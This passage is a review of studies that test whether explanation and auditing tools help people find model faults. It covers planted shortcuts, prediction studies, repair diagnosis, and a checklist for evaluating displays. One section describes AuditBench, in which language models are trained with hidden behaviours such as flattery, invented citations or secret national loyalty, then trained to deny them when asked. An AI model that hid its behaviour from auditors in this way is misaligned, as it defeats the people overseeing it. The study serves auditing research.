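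spurious score = share of these X-rays that the model now assigns to the youngest group

A model with a score above 0.85 is faulty. A model is sound if it scores below 0.1 for every shortcut and every group.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested sound models, which let them measure false alarms. They showed a sound model X-rays with the tag and compared its saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound model and from 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty one, depending on the method. The maps therefore tended to highlight the tag whether or not the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity for both models, so a test without sound models would have ranked the method most prone to false alarms as the best.

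A less visible shortcut, a blurred background, was hard to detect with any of the saliency methods, even for someone who knew to look for it.

The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated classifiers of dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
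|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, so the user has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can reveal it. People who saw saliency maps were less keen on the faulty model than people who saw only predictions. But a median of 3 means that they were undecided, and an undecided tester may well let the model through.

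This is the best evidence about faults that users don't expect, though it comes from pictures. Faults might be easier to spot in text, because a suspicious word is easier to see than a blur, or harder, because a shortcut might be an ordinary word like "not". Later researchers have used the same kind of planted fault to check tests that are easier to run. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses a model with a known shortcut to see whether a new set of automatic faithfulness tests identifies the saliency method that best exposes it.

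### Predicting the next output

Researchers can also test explanations without planting a fault, by asking people to predict what a model will do and then running it to check their answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation this way on 32 students who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Most students saw only one method and one dataset. One model classified the tone of sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether somebody earned over $50,000 a year.

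In the first test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted its outputs for the same new cases again. In the second test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

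The examples included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so students couldn't succeed by giving the correct answer themselves. The new cases also came without explanations, because some explanations give the output away.

On film reviews, students predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly without explanations. The best method, which combined the other four, raised accuracy by 3.8 points with a margin of error of 11.1, and one method lowered it by 1.9. None of the changes for text was statistically significant. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (±8.8). Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (±8.6) with the two datasets combined.

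Those two successes are weaker evidence than they look, because Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will look significant by chance. The margins of error are also wide, so some of the other methods could be useful without the study detecting it.

An explanation can be accurate and still fail this test. For example, the model classified "A bittersweet film" as positive, and one method's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough to make that output very likely. The altered sentence, which the model classified as negative, began "A teary film". The explanation applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it didn't help students with the altered sentence.

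Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For text, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Ratings may be related to usefulness, but not clearly enough to be a basis for choosing a display.

The text model was a small recurrent network, so the numbers are out of date. The design does not seem to have a direct successor for large language models, but it would suit them, since anyone can rerun a model on an altered prompt.

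### Language models that hide what they were trained to do

For current chatbots, the closest equivalent to a planted word is a planted behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country. One of their training methods and two of their auditing tools draw on work by Marks and colleagues (2025).

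Each behaviour was planted in some models through conversations that demonstrated it, and in others through 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models were then trained, by either a milder or a stronger method, not to confess when asked. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of secrecy training make 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one extra tool. After its investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every model and tool.

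| Agent's extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Auditor writes the start of the answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools look only at outputs. Without the helper model to vary the prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change hidden states helped on some models. On those that had learned from documents and received the milder secrecy training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. But the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

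This result is discouraging for people who want to look inside the network, although the test was not entirely fair to their methods. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder were applied to 50 general prompts, which might reveal no trace of a secret loyalty that only affects answers about one country. An agent that reads results as text might also miss a pattern that a person would see in a picture. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good clues in separate tests often failed to help the agent because it used them too little, couldn't pick out the useful clues, or didn't turn them into the right guess.

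The best tool found the planted behaviour in over 80% of audits when the models had learned it from documents, but helped much less when they had learned it from conversations. A developer who tested a tool only on models trained on documents would greatly overestimate it, and nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour an accidental fault would resemble more.

Unlike the X-ray study, AuditBench doesn't test whether an auditor would wrongly report a fault in a sound model. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and the agent must always make ten guesses.

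### Choosing the right repair

Finding a fault is useful mainly because somebody can then fix it. In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested the fixing step on faults in the code that runs a transformer. In one real case, a software library merged the tables that produce queries, keys and values into a single table for speed, but kept the old ones. Later training adjusted the old tables, which the model no longer used. The program reported no errors, and the only symptom was that training had no effect on the model's behaviour.

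The tool DEFault++ measures the parts of a transformer during training, then diagnoses in three steps whether there is a fault, which part has it, and what caused it. It also lists the measurements that support the diagnosis. The result is a very simple picture of the model that a person can read in a few seconds.

Jahan and colleagues gave 21 people four scenarios based on real faults and asked them to choose a repair. Each person saw only logs, outputs and similar evidence for two scenarios, and also saw the diagnosis for the other two.

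| Faulty part | Was the diagnosed cause right? | Correct repairs without diagnosis | Correct repairs with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Yes | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Position information | No | 4 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| Stored keys and values | No | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Choice of attention type | No | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| All four | | 24 of 42 (57%) | 35 of 42 (83%) |

The tool named the right part every time but the wrong cause in three of the four scenarios, and people still did better with it. This gives some support to simple displays, because a rough answer that points to the right place can be enough. The result may also be partly due to the test's format. People picked a repair rather than writing one, and someone who has just read that the fault is in the stored keys and values has an obvious reason to prefer a repair that mentions them.

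The diagnosis also raised confidence, from 3.38 to 4.00 out of 5. All four scenarios contained a fault and the tool always identified the right part, so the study can't show what people would do if it identified the wrong part or raised a false alarm. In automatic tests on a benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and sound training runs, the reported scores imply that DEFault++ raised false alarms on about 21% of the sound runs for models that read a whole text at once, and about 9% for models that generate text.

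Jahan and colleagues also compared planted faults with real ones. On planted faults, the tool's F1 score for naming the exact cause was about 0.86. They then reproduced 11 faults that developers had reported, and the tool detected eight and named the right cause for four. One of the three it missed crashed the program before there was anything to measure. The two results aren't directly comparable and 11 is a small number, but the drop suggests that a score on planted faults alone may overstate how well a tool handles real ones. The models were also small, with at most 125 million parameters.

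### Finding the wrong step in written reasoning

Displays of a model's written reasoning are easier to test, because a researcher can know which step is wrong and ask people to find it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who used an interactive graph of the steps identified the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for people who read the plain text. Finding the wrong step is much closer to failure analysis than answering a quiz about how transformers work.

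Finding the wrong step in a network's written reasoning doesn't show why the network produced it, because the written reasoning is not the network's computation. The graph is a better way to read outputs, but its success doesn't show that a display of hidden states would help.

Simplifying the text can also hide the mistake. ReasonDiag, the display by Chen and colleagues, keeps a long text manageable by letting users filter out less important steps, judged partly by how other steps depend on them. But if a model states a crucial condition and then never uses it, no later step depends on that condition, and the filter might remove the step that would reveal the omission.

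### What people can find from outputs alone

Someone who wants to improve a model can learn a lot without examining its internals. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses one language model to criticise another. The judge model comments on each answer and scores it. The tool then groups the comments into recurring problems, counts them, and lets the user click from a problem to the answers that have it.

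The judge found nothing wrong with 78.4% of the answers that the open model Mixtral 8x7B gave to school maths problems. It found calculation errors in 13.2% and misunderstood questions in 11.8%, and some answers had both. A developer could address the calculation errors by connecting the model to a calculator, without knowing anything about its hidden states.

CLEAR shows how common a problem is, which a display of one failure can't do, but it doesn't show where in the network the problem arises. "Calculation errors" might come from how the model splits numbers into tokens or from a digit it computes and then loses, which would need different repairs.

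Yehudai and colleagues evaluated CLEAR by asking 12 practitioners and researchers for their opinions. They planted no faults, so the study doesn't show that CLEAR's list of problems is right. The participants gave CLEAR 4.25 out of 5 for saving time and 3.83 for trustworthiness, and some found the listed problems too vague. A judge that doesn't see the correct answers can also miss errors or invent them.

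Still, a display has to improve on what users can learn from outputs alone. People in the dog-breed study relied on outputs, and the most successful auditing tools used only outputs. A test that omits this comparison, or omits sound models, can make a poor display look good. Suppose, for example, that users examine ten faulty models and ten sound ones using outputs alone, then examine a matching set using a display of hidden states.

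| | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the display | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 + 3 = 12 of 20 |
| With outputs alone | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 + 8 = 15 of 20 |

A study that included only faulty models would report that the display raised detection from 70% to 90%. Including sound models shows that the display mostly made people suspicious. They flagged 16 of the 20 models, and nearly half of those 16 were sound.

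The display might still be the better choice if missing a fault does a lot of harm. It avoids two missed faults but raises five more false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed fault does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. In practice, though, fewer than half of models are faulty. If only 50 in 1,000 are, the display catches ten more faults but raises 475 more false alarms, so a missed fault would have to do more than 47.5 times as much harm.

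### A checklist for judging a display

None of these studies puts one display through all of the following tests, but each test has at least one study behind it.

1. It finds the fault. Plant several kinds, including some that involve more than one word, and confirm that the model relies on each of them, as Bastings and colleagues did. Don't tell users what to look for, because in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues the one method that worked did so only for people who had been warned.
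2. It clears sound models. Include models without the fault and report how often users flag them. The same 2022 study found that saliency maps highlighted a hospital tag even when the model ignored it.
3. It beats an output-only baseline. Give another group the model's outputs and the same amount of time, with help in varying the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this help made the difference between the best tools and ordinary chat.
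4. It lets people predict new cases. Ask for predictions before and after users see the display, on inputs it hasn't already explained, and include plenty of cases where the model is wrong. Hase and Bansal provide the design, and their results are a reason not to accept ratings instead.
5. It leads to the right repair. Ask users to choose or make a repair, and check it against one that is known to work. Jahan and colleagues did this with real faults, and a stricter version would include diagnoses that point to the wrong part and models that need no repair.
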